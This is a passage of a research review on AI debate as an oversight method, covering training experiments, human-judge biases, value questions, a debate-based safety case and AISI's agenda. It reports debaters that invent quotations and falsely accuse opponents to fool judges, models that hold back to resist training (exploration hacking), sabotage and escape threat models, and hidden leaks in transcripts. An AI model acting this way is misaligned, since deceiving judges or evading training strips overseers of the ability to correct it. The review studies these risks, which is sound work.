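Bob learned some useful habits, such as pointing out steps that Alice had skipped. He also learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but this made no difference because his reward was higher whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem.

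These results depended on limiting Bob's criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, he wrote at length and won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. A word limit prevents this, but it may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake.

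The design differs from the 2018 proposal, in which neither debater has to lie, because Bob can win only by attacking Alice's answer, even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this and compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. They think it is acceptable for Bob to lie if this improves Alice's answers, because developers would use only her first answer after training. But Alice and Bob are the same model, so the model that developers use was also rewarded for bluffing. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work.

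Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment by another team, which trained Qwen3-30B models on an easier set of mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Accuracy can rise despite this because Alice still gains by being right as long as the judge rejects wrong answers somewhat more often than right ones. Kenton and colleagues think the debaters had nearly mastered these problems before training, which led the other team to limit the debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit.

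Both experiments assumed that the judge would respond to the truth, and it did not. Kenton and colleagues tested this assumption more directly by freezing Alice and training only Bob, this time using the correct answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when the reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too noisy to learn from. A critic may therefore recognise right answers better than the judge does, which is the condition Elasky and colleagues identified, and still struggle to convince the judge.

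Persuasive skill may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, models that learned from the correct answers did noticeably worse on new problems, but the ability to win over the judge suffered less. This is probably because a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while the mathematics changes. If tricks work on a few problems, a model could therefore learn to use them widely.

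However, some evidence suggests that training rewards truth. The researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, but she learned during training to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake. This is a mild test, as they acknowledge, because a model can probably drop an instruction to lie more easily than a habit of lying from earlier training.

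It is also unclear how much the critic's own training contributes. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, critics that didn't train alongside Alice were no more helpful than having no critic. But they also cite an experiment that imitated training by generating several arguments and keeping the best. In that experiment, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

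### Prover-estimator debate with real models

Guan and Hou trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate on questions about long stories. Stronger models judged the final subclaims. They trained the estimator after every batch of debates but the prover only after every fifth batch, so that the estimator could keep up with changes in the prover's strategy.

Neither player learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate he gave almost every subclaim a probability near 50%. Alice's average reward stayed near or below zero. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claim she was meant to support, so the arguments lacked the stability that the theory requires. The verdicts on the final subclaims were also noisy.

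The most basic failure was that the players didn't find good responses to each other, which the theory assumes they will. According to the paper's abstract, the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses, but the paper's measurements show that Alice hardly changed from her starting point. She was updated only about 20 times in a run of 100 rounds, which might explain this without any flaw in the protocol.

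Guan and Hou argue that the problem is structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence is thin, since the models were small, the debates were shallow, and no test included a deliberately hidden flaw. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether larger models would learn to debate well.

### Style and human judges

The judges in these training experiments were language models. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater's style can sway people. Each of 369 participants read one debate about a detective story and chose between two suspects, earning a small bonus if they chose correctly. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent person. Both could use only facts from the story.

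For each of four stories, the researchers generated an ordinary debate and then had a model rewrite one side's later speeches in a style meant to trigger a particular bias. The opening statements and the opponent's speeches stayed the same. Each speech had a plan that specified its arguments and evidence, and the rewrites that used fallacies or jargon followed the original plan. The anchoring rewrites also changed the order of the information, because people tend to give too much weight to what they hear first. The verbosity rewrites added a supporting reason.

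| Style | What changed | Shift towards that side | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Order and framing of the information | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Flawed reasoning, such as false dilemmas | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Technical or legal-sounding wording | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Longer speeches and one more reason | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

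Together, these styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. No single style had a statistically significant effect, and the study doesn't show which matters most. The result for verbosity is also ambiguous, because a longer argument may contain an extra reason, and a reader may reasonably give weight to it.

The opponent's speeches stayed the same, so the opponent couldn't point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. The study therefore shows that people are susceptible to these styles, but not whether an opponent could counter them. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other, so typical attempts may have less effect. But the debaters were following instructions, and a model in training could try thousands of variations and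 keep whatever worked.

Recognising the manipulation might help people resist it. The 30% or so of participants who correctly identified which side had used it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, so people may have been more likely to see bias in a side they had already rejected.

The participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The truthful side spoke first in the same two stories throughout, so the gap may be due to those stories being easier rather than to speaking order.

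If two debaters play identical roles, both can learn the same style and its effects may cancel out. The effects may not cancel out when one debater proposes answers and the other only criticises them, because different tricks may work in each role.

### Cycles and moving targets

Irving and colleagues feared that, even with a good judge, training might cycle between honesty and lying if honest debaters lost the ability to refute lies. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by testing versions of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Both improved at first, and their win rates became fairly stable after about 40% of the run, with no clear sign of cycling. A stronger test would check whether a late Bob can still refute the tricks of a much earlier Alice, since that is the ability Bob might have lost.

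The choice of protocol may also affect the stability of training. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* states that training is much more stable when honesty is a dominant strategy than when the guarantee depends on a Stackelberg equilibrium. The paper doesn't test this experimentally, but the reasoning is plausible. If honesty is dominant, the same play is best against every opponent, so what a debater learns early in training remains useful later. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the estimator (Bob) has to keep adjusting his odds to the latest strategy of the prover (Alice).

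This advantage still depends on reliable verdicts, because a judge who rewards bluffing makes bluffing the better strategy. Lechner and colleagues also show that competition between debaters can be a worse way to learn than cooperation, though a shared reward would bring back the risk that they agree on a lie.

### How to tell honesty from persuasion

Both honesty and persuasion can win debates, so a rising win rate doesn't show which one a model has learned. Researchers can learn more by assigning sides and testing the model against the same opponent before and after training. Suppose that before training it wins 60% of debates when defending the truth and 40% when defending a falsehood. If training raises these figures to 75% and 55%, the model has become more persuasive on both sides, but its advantage from defending the truth is still 20 percentage points. If they change to 75% and 25%,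 that advantage has grown to 50 points.

Researchers could use Liu and colleagues' method to test whether a trained debater's success depends partly on style. They could rewrite its speeches in plain language, keeping every claim and piece of evidence, and show both versions to new judges. If the debater does much worse in plain language, some of its success came from style. For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest checking the results with a more powerful model that took no part in training, although this model may share some of the original judge's weaknesses.

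Questions that the judge gets wrong even after a good debate would be especially useful for testing whether a model has learned to be honest or to please the judge. When the truth is also the most convincing answer, both kinds of model will give it. Researchers could keep some of the misjudged questions out of training, confirm separately that the model knows the right answers, and then ask it the questions directly. An honest model would answer correctly, while one that had learned to please the judge would repeat the judge's mistakes.

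## Can debate settle questions of value, strategy and judgment?

Suppose a company has to decide whether to launch a new electric bicycle in March or delay it for six months to improve the battery. Alice argues for the delay and Bob for launching in March. In most debate experiments so far, the researchers already knew the right answer. Here nobody knows it, and waiting won't reveal it, because if the company launches in March and sales disappoint, nobody will learn how a September launch would have gone.

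The judge can check some facts, such as how many batteries failed in testing. But the debaters may agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether a 1-in-10,000 risk of fire is acceptable. The judge has nothing to test that judgment against, unlike in the prime-counting game, which ended at a number the judge could test.

The debaters may also disagree about concepts. Alice might say that the bicycle isn't "ready". Cross-examination can make her explain what she means, but it can't show that the company should use the word her way. Irving and colleagues point out that people routinely reason with complex concepts that nobody can formalise, and that debating such concepts is hard. The decision may also depend on a dozen considerations, none decisive alone, but a debate follows a single line of argument.

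The theory assumes that a right answer exists. As Lechner and colleagues describe it, work on scalable oversight treats people's true preferences as a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suggest that the right answer to a question of value might be the one a person would give after learning everything relevant, correcting for bias and thinking for as long as necessary. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell are unsure whether the idea is well defined for real people, and they expect some disagreements to persist even after such reflection.

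### Choosing the better answer

Barnes and Christiano changed the rules so that the judge decides which of two answers is better, because some statements are hard to call true or false, such as "The King of France is bald" when France has no king. If Bob says that the battery is safe, Alice doesn't have to prove him wrong. She can answer that it is safe up to 35°C and untested above that, and the judge can prefer her answer without defining "safe".

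But the judge still needs a standard for deciding which answer is "better". A judge who cares most about injuries and one who cares most about jobs may accept the same facts and choose different answers.

A single judge's preferences may also be circular. The judge might prefer launching now to waiting two months, because two months of testing would find little. The judge might also prefer waiting two months to waiting six, because the longer delay would miss the summer season, but prefer waiting six months to launching now, because that would leave time to fix the battery. Whichever option Alice names, Bob can then name one the judge prefers. Since no option would be best, training would reward debaters for guessing each other's choice.

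### Adding up weak evidence

To deal with many considerations at once, Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise the evidence and the other attack any part of the summary. Alice's summary might look like this, with invented figures:

| Effect of delaying | Alice's estimate (£ million) |
|---|---|
| Fewer recalls and injury claims | +4.0 |
| Better reviews | +2.0 |
| Lost spring and summer sales | −3.0 |
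| Customers lost to a rival | −1.0 |
| Penalties owed to shops | −0.5 |
| Total | +1.5 |

If Bob thinks the lost sales would come to £5 million, he disputes that line. The judge then only has to settle that figure, and if Bob is right, the total falls to −£0.5 million.

Irving and colleagues say this works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they aren't sure it works in general. Suppose a recall would bankrupt the company unless it had already earned money from spring sales. The value of avoiding a recall then depends on the sales figure, so each line can look reasonable while the total is wrong. Bob can attack how Alice combined the lines, but the judge then has to think about the whole table at once.

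Small exaggerations are a problem even with simple addition. If Alice makes each of the five figures £0.4 million too favourable, the true total is −£0.5 million. A judge probably can't tell £4 million from £3.6 million, so Bob can't clearly refute any single line. Unstable arguments cause the same problem in prover-estimator debate.

Irving and colleagues also suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point. If Alice says there is a 60% chance that the rival will launch late, Bob has to show that 60% is too high, not just that the rival might launch on time.

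This lets an honest debater build a strong case from weak evidence. Suppose five warning signs are each twice as likely to appear if the battery is faulty as if it isn't. Starting from even odds, one sign raises the probability of a fault to 67%, and five independent signs raise it to 97%. Bob gains nothing by calling any one sign weak, because Alice has already said so. But if all five signs come from one test rig and always appear together, they count as one, and the probability is only 67%. The judge has to decide whether the signs are independent. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

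Barnes and Christiano deal with such connections by making each probability depend on earlier answers. Suppose Alice's plan needs the rival to launch late and the company's new batteries to arrive on time, but both companies use the same supplier. If the supplier is quick, the rival launches on time, and if it is slow, the batteries arrive late. Each condition of Alice's plan has a 50% chance, but they can't both be met. Bob can say that the rival has a 50% chance of being late and that, if it is, the batteries have no chance of arriving on time. Given only the two separate 50% figures, the judge might have multiplied them and concluded that the plan had a 25% chance.

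A forecast also needs an outcome before anyone can score it. The rival's launch date will show whether Alice's 60% was reasonable. No event will test a claim that delay has a 70% chance of being the right choice, so debaters can only predict what the judge will think of it.

Even good rules for combining evidence leave out expert intuitions that nobody can turn into a checkable argument. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough for debate to verify.

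### Showing that a question can't be settled

A debater could argue that the launch question has no confident answer, because delay protects customers, launching protects jobs, and the judge can't compare the two. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this answer if the debater can defend it. In their holiday example, Alice says that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To refute her, Bob has to find an advantage of Bali that Alaska doesn't offset with an incomparable advantage of its own. In the bicycle debate, an opponent could show that a recall would eliminate more jobs than the delay. Delay would then be better for both customers and staff, so the judge wouldn't have to weigh one group's interests against the other's.

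Developers would notice if debaters claimed not to know the answer so often that debate became useless, but they might miss a debater that answers an open question confidently and wins because its opponent can't show that the question is open.

Someone also has to decide what to do after such a verdict. Irving and Askell suggest choosing an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or leaving the decision to further human deliberation. They believe inaction is usually a safe fallback for long-term safety, but it isn't always possible. For example, a driver whose brakes have failed still has to swerve left or right.

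For the bicycle company, waiting is one of the two options being debated. If an unsettled debate means waiting, Alice can get the delay she wants just by arguing that the question is too hard. The company would do better to look for a plan both sides could accept, such as selling a few hundred bicycles in one city first.

### Questions with no single right answer

Some questions may have no right answer, or several. A commenter on OpenAI's physics debates gave the example of whether viruses are alive. Viruses carry genes and evolve, but they can't reproduce outside a cell. Once people know this, they can drop the question, because "alive" is too vague to settle it. Irving and Askell would let a judge declare a tie. But the commenter pointed out that someone faced with two possible acts still has to choose one, even after deciding that "right" is too vague. The company, for example, would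 still have to decide whether to launch in March.

A verdict on a question of value, strategy or judgment could record what the judge thinks after hearing the arguments. It could also be an estimate of what the judge would think in reflective equilibrium, although nobody could check the estimate. Or the judge could apply a standard that people have already chosen, for example that a new bicycle must not injure more riders than the current model.

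Sometimes a community's norms determine the right answer. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. Irving and Askell note that the correct action in one community may be to return at least half, and that researchers could find this out by asking players what someone should return. The answer may differ in other communities.

Debate is easiest to defend when it is used to apply a standard people have chosen, because the debaters then argue about consequences rather than values. This use also fits Barnes and Christiano's aim that a model recommending a plan should report to people the consequences it predicts.

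Debaters can still influence how people choose the standard. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can frame evidence strategically even when the statements are accurate and the verdict is correct. "199 of 200 batteries passed" and "one battery in 200 failed" describe the same test, but they may leave the company's directors with different views about acceptable risk.

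### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what a person already believes, rather than by its logic. A judge who favours early launches might accept this argument: successful companies launch early, this company will launch early, so it will succeed. The conclusion doesn't follow, because unsuccessful companies may launch early too.

Irving and colleagues worry that a debate may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge rejects. Because the debate follows only one path, the honest side may never get to defend that premise. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post argued that the most persistent disagreements are between whole worldviews whose beliefs help protect one another, so opponents can't find a step that both accept.

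Irving and Askell think debate could amplify a judge's existing tendencies. It would help judges who are willing to correct their biases to notice them, but would make judges who like hearing their biases confirmed more biased. They suspect that a judge's ability determines which happens, but they call this an intuition.

Developers could try to select or train better judges. Irving and colleagues cite research in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted how prone people were to belief bias. But measuring a judge's accuracy requires questions with known answers, and skill on those may not carry over to questions of value.

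Irving and Askell suggest a way to detect some biases without knowing the right answer. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers and found that otherwise identical résumés got different response rates depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter. Researchers could test whether a debate reduces the name's influence. The bicycle company could check whether judges' verdicts change depending on whether they hear that an engineer or a sales manager proposed the delay.

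### Controversial claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, including one about whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind. The table gives the share of correct judgments before and after a session.

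| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. These figures are the gaps between debate and consultancy after the sessions, and the smaller gap isn't statistically significant. Debate added about 7 points in both groups. Its lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges mainly because consultancy misled them. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates.

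Judges were still overconfident after a debate. Their Brier score (the mean squared error of their stated confidence, where lower is better) was 0.231, compared with 0.335 after a consultancy. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

The experiment is a fairly weak test of belief bias, because sceptical judges were almost as accurate as mainstream ones at the start. Their general beliefs apparently had little effect on how they judged these particular claims. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

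All the claims had factual answers, so the study doesn't show whether debate improves judgments about values. Someone can learn that surgical masks block more than cloth ones and still not know whether a government should require them. For the bicycle company, the results suggest that a debate could correct a director's mistaken belief about battery fires, but not that it would help the directors decide how much risk to accept.

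### Debates about moral questions

Some of the researchers who studied prior beliefs about science had earlier run an experiment with moral questions. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) began with 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinions and kept the 145 on which each of four models gave a consistent view when the wording changed. The models then debated these questions in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

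Before some of the debates, the researchers told the models about a judge who was likely to disagree with their view, then asked them to choose a side to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge was likely to favour, but they rarely switched when they were given no description of the judge.

The original proposal lets debaters choose their answers so that nobody has to lie. On moral questions, training could then reward debaters for agreeing with what the judge already thinks. A debater who does this on a factual question risks losing to an opponent with evidence, but there may be no such evidence on a moral question.

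The models were more persuasive when they defended their own views, which the researchers take as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have shared those views. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. That side may have had the better case, or the judge may have already made up its mind. Without right answers, we can't tell which from this experiment.

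## Could a developer rest a safety case on debate?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Google DeepMind has committed to writing safety cases for some future AI systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), outlined such an argument for a system trained through debate. They concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet make it convincingly.

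In their scenario, an AI company uses a system for its own AI research. One copy discusses research ideas with staff and can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, and after perhaps 12 hours it returns something like a research paper, having done work that would take people one or two weeks. Staff then wipe the datacentre. The questions don't involve value judgments.

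The main danger is sabotage. For example, the agent might fake data to make a useful safety technique look worthless. Buhl and colleagues also consider hidden malware and escape from the datacentre, but they work through only the sabotage argument. A full case would also have to cover the copy that talks to staff, which might manipulate them.

Their argument has four claims: training has made the agent good at debate; an agent that is good at debate rarely gives wrong answers; its mistakes stay rare while the company uses it; and mistakes that rare can't add up to a disaster.

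### Has training made the agent good at debate?

This claim requires that neither debater could gain much by switching to any other strategy, however different. Buhl and colleagues propose supporting this with a proof that such debaters exist and need only realistic amounts of computation, along with evidence that further training has stopped helping. But a flat training curve shows only that small changes no longer help. Guan and Hou's small models also never found good strategies for prover-estimator debate.

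Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Suppose Bob knows an argument that would expose a kind of sabotage but never uses it. In one common training method, a model makes several attempts at a problem and learns from those that score above the group's average. If all eight of Bob's attempts leave the argument out and score 0.4, none is above average, so he learns nothing from them. The training curve flattens, and the developer may think training is complete.

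In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built test models that deliberately held back in this way. The models resisted training on the chosen tasks but did well on related ones. Monitoring could detect these models, and training on examples of good work quickly restored their hidden abilities. Some leading models also reasoned about holding back when they had enough information about their training. The study doesn't show that a model would learn to resist training without researchers teaching it to.

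A developer would therefore need an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards it could have found. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get one, but they suggest several approaches:

- Let a trusted model make many attempts at each debate and keep its best. If the trained model does worse than this, it may be holding back.
- Freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, she was probably already playing about as well as she could.
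- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Examine the network's internals for signs that some extra training data would have an unusually large effect on its reward.

Training Bob against a frozen Alice works only if Bob tries to beat her. If they are copies of a model with its own goal, both may hold back. Buhl and colleagues expect to need new ways of looking inside models to deal with this.

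A big attraction of an exploration guarantee is that developers wouldn't have to define or detect scheming. They would only have to show that the model gets nearly as much reward as it could. This helps only if the reward is good, because a model that explores thoroughly will also find the judge's weaknesses, as Bob did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

### Does being good at debate mean being right?

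Developers can't check the agent's hardest answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical procedure that would be far too large to run. In this procedure, every argument and counterargument is written out and a judge assesses every endpoint. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true even after small errors.

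A proof about the protocol would support the comparison. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, though they wrote before it was published and later corrected. They expected it to return no answer when an argument was unstable, which would make it less useful but no less safe. In the corrected protocol, however, Alice may earn almost nothing on such a question whether she tells the truth or lies. Developers would need some way to recognise and discard her answers to these questions.

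Even the full procedure could reach a wrong answer, since it can't use knowledge that nobody can put into an argument. A dishonest debater could also shift the meaning of a word between parts of an argument, and prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to expose this.

The judges may also make consistent mistakes. If a model stands in for human judges, the developer would have to show that it reproduces their judgments accurately. The model might deliberately misrepresent those judgments, perhaps to help the system being trained. Tests might show that the judge model can't do this, but Buhl and colleagues aren't sure such tests would work for very capable judges.

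For the human part, they suggest trial debates on questions with known answers. Results so far fall well short of what the case needs. Elasky and colleagues describe their May 2026 study as a test of one narrow prerequisite of this safety case, that debate gives a weak judge a better signal than the alternatives. The prerequisite held for three of five pairs of models. AI researchers judging questions in their own field would probably do better than the non-experts in Carro and colleagues' experiment, but nobody knows how rare systematic errors must be for the safety case to hold.

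### Will the agent stay honest in use?

An agent might behave well in training and differently afterwards, either because it meets new kinds of question or because it was only pretending. Buhl and colleagues would therefore keep training it while the company uses it. Debates would test each of its actions, with questions such as "is this the right next action?", and the company would regularly update the agent using the results. The company would use the agent's finished paper only if it passed every one of a series of debates. Repeating debates helps against errors that vary from one debate to the next, but it doesn't help when judges always miss the same flaw.

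Continued training limits the total damage rather than preventing every mistake. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on the total loss is

ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions between updates, T is the total number of decisions, and ε′ is the share of mistakes left after debate training. Suppose a bad decision costs at most £100, the company updates the model every ten decisions, and 1% of decisions are still mistakes. Over a million decisions, each part of the bound comes to £1 million, so the average loss is at most about £2 per decision. With four times as many decisions, the first part only doubles but the second quadruples.

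Relying on later updates to correct bad decisions may be acceptable when no decision can cost more than £100. If one decision could release a dangerous system, the harm might happen before the next update. The safety case therefore covers only low-stakes settings, in which a few bad decisions can't do much damage. It would also fail if updates came too slowly or if the agent found a way to switch them off.

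### Can the setting tolerate the remaining mistakes?

Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining mistake does as much harm as possible. They argue that successful sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can take in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and sabotage needs 30 bad ones. If mistakes are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is less than one in a million.

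But an agent could also average 1% by taking 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others. In its 2025 research agenda, UK AISI acknowledges that learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as random, whereas an advanced model might choose when to fail. The safety case therefore needs a limit on both the number of mistakes and how they cluster.

The agent may also become more capable through continued training and need fewer bad actions to cause harm. It could write papers that are misleading without being false, and their effects could build up over months. Wiping the datacentre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate between runs, but it might interfere with the wiping, or copies of the same model might settle on the same plan without communicating.

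A safety case limited to low stakes could still be valuable if it let people use early advanced systems for safety research. For higher stakes, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. They also hope people will be least likely to miss the worst errors. They are far from confident in either idea.

### Correct answers chosen for another purpose

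The four claims are about whether answers are correct, but a correct answer can still be harmful. Suppose a company asks for a program, and four programs would do the job equally well. One of them has a subtle weakness that an attacker could use later. A debate about whether the program works gives Alice no reason to avoid that one. Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, call this the exploitable search problem. They propose a game to stop Alice from using her free choices to serve a hidden goal:

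1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some answers "evil".
2. Alice gives an answer. If Bob's rule doesn't label it evil, she wins.
3. If the rule does label it evil, Bob wins only if he can produce an equally good answer that it accepts.

Bob's best strategy is to accept only one of the four programs, at random, and call the rest evil. If Alice always picks the program with the weakness, he can always reject it. If she picks at random, she wins a quarter of the time whatever he does. So at equilibrium, the flawed program appears a quarter of the time instead of always.

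Pfau and Irving assume that every bad answer has a good one near it that scores about as well. Random choice then gives a good answer at least half the time. One reader objected that random choice could make a well-behaved Alice worse, since she would have to vary her answers too. The reply was that a well-behaved Alice is already close to random among good answers, while one with a hidden goal would find it hard to pursue the same goal from one answer to the next. That might prevent slow sabotage, but it doesn't help if a single bad answer could be catastrophic.

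The same reader preferred to penalise answers that a human expert would be unlikely to give. Pfau and Irving argued that this needs a steady supply of human work and might limit the model to human ability. They don't know whether their own game works for players with limited computation. They suggest making the game easier to learn by restricting Bob to rules that a short prompt can describe, so that Alice has to vary the things that matter rather than the names of variables.

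Debate can deal with some of these cases on its own. If Alice leaves an important point out of her research advice, Bob can win by raising it, provided a person would see its importance once told. The cases are harder when people wouldn't recognise the harm even after an explanation, or when each answer looks harmless but many of them together cause harm.

### Information hidden in an honest debate

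*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Rayne Holland, Liming Zhu and Jason Xue, 2026) studies a debater who debates well but also uses the transcript to pass on information. In its example, Alice can prove that a bridge is unsafe, but she chooses evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

In their mathematical model, Alice has two aims, to win the debate and to reveal a hidden fact Q. The model uses the version of doubly efficient debate in which she states a probability for each step and a random draw then decides the step. She adds a small amount Δ to every probability if Q is true and subtracts it if Q is false. If Δ is less than 1/(16d), where d is 150 times the Lipschitz constant K, an honest Bob almost never has grounds for a successful challenge. When K is 1, the limit is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. If the procedure answers "yes"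 75% of the time, Alice still wins between about 73.8% and 76.3% of debates.

Each step reveals very little, but over T steps the transcript reveals at least an amount proportional to Δ²T, until it has revealed all of Q. For K = 1, ignoring constant factors, this bound guarantees a full leak only after nearly six million steps. The result shows that honest play doesn't rule out leaks, but it isn't evidence that this method would leak much in a short debate.

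Alice can reveal more about Q when a question has several right answers. Holland and colleagues give the example of searching a list for any marked entry. If both halves of the list contain marked entries, she can favour one half when Q is true and the other when it is false, which gives away information about Q even though every answer is correct.

To limit the leak from biased probabilities, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's average error over many recent steps. Catching a bias of 1/2,400 takes a window of 256 steps, and catching half that takes 1,024. A debater who keeps up a detectable bias then wins at most one debate in 150, while an unbiased debater with a true claim wins at least three in five. But the judge has to check the whole window, and checking even one step takes an impractical number of ratings. Alice might also avoid detection by alternating the direction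 of her bias in a prearranged pattern so that the errors cancel out. Holland and colleagues don't claim to have made transcripts confidential.

### AISI's research agenda

AISI published its alignment agenda in May 2025, alongside the safety case. It planned to break proposals such as debate into separate problems and fund specialists to solve them. It began with honesty because many routes to serious harm involve deception, and people could ask an honest system whether a plan was dangerous. AISI looks for "asymptotic guarantees", proofs that a system will meet a specification if training has enough good data, time and model capacity. Experiments would then have to show that real training gets close enough.

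The table compares some of the agenda's problems with later work.

| Problem | Work so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obfuscated arguments | Prover-estimator debate and the simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* | A way to handle unstable arguments |
| Testing debate in practice | Experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Carro and colleagues and others | Successful training with prover-estimator debate |
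| Exploration hacking | Test models and ways to detect them, by Jang and colleagues | An exploration guarantee |
| Systematic human error | A rule that lets Bob mark questions as unreliable | An efficient way for Bob to choose them |
| Unexploitable search | Pfau and Irving's game | Evidence that it works with limited computation |

AISI researchers also helped to prove that a judge needs to read only a tiny part of a debate. Work on other problems in the agenda is less advanced. One is to define honesty separately from correctness, since an honest system can be wrong. Such a definition might reduce the need for stable arguments. Another is to find ways to make unstable arguments stable, but the correction to prover-estimator debate weakened the case for the main method proposed so far.

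Much of the later work came from researchers outside AISI, as planned in the agenda. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first awards from the Alignment Project, an international fund AISI set up in July 2025. The fund received more than 800 applications and grew from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its projects range well beyond debate. For example, one team of economists is studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications have closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.
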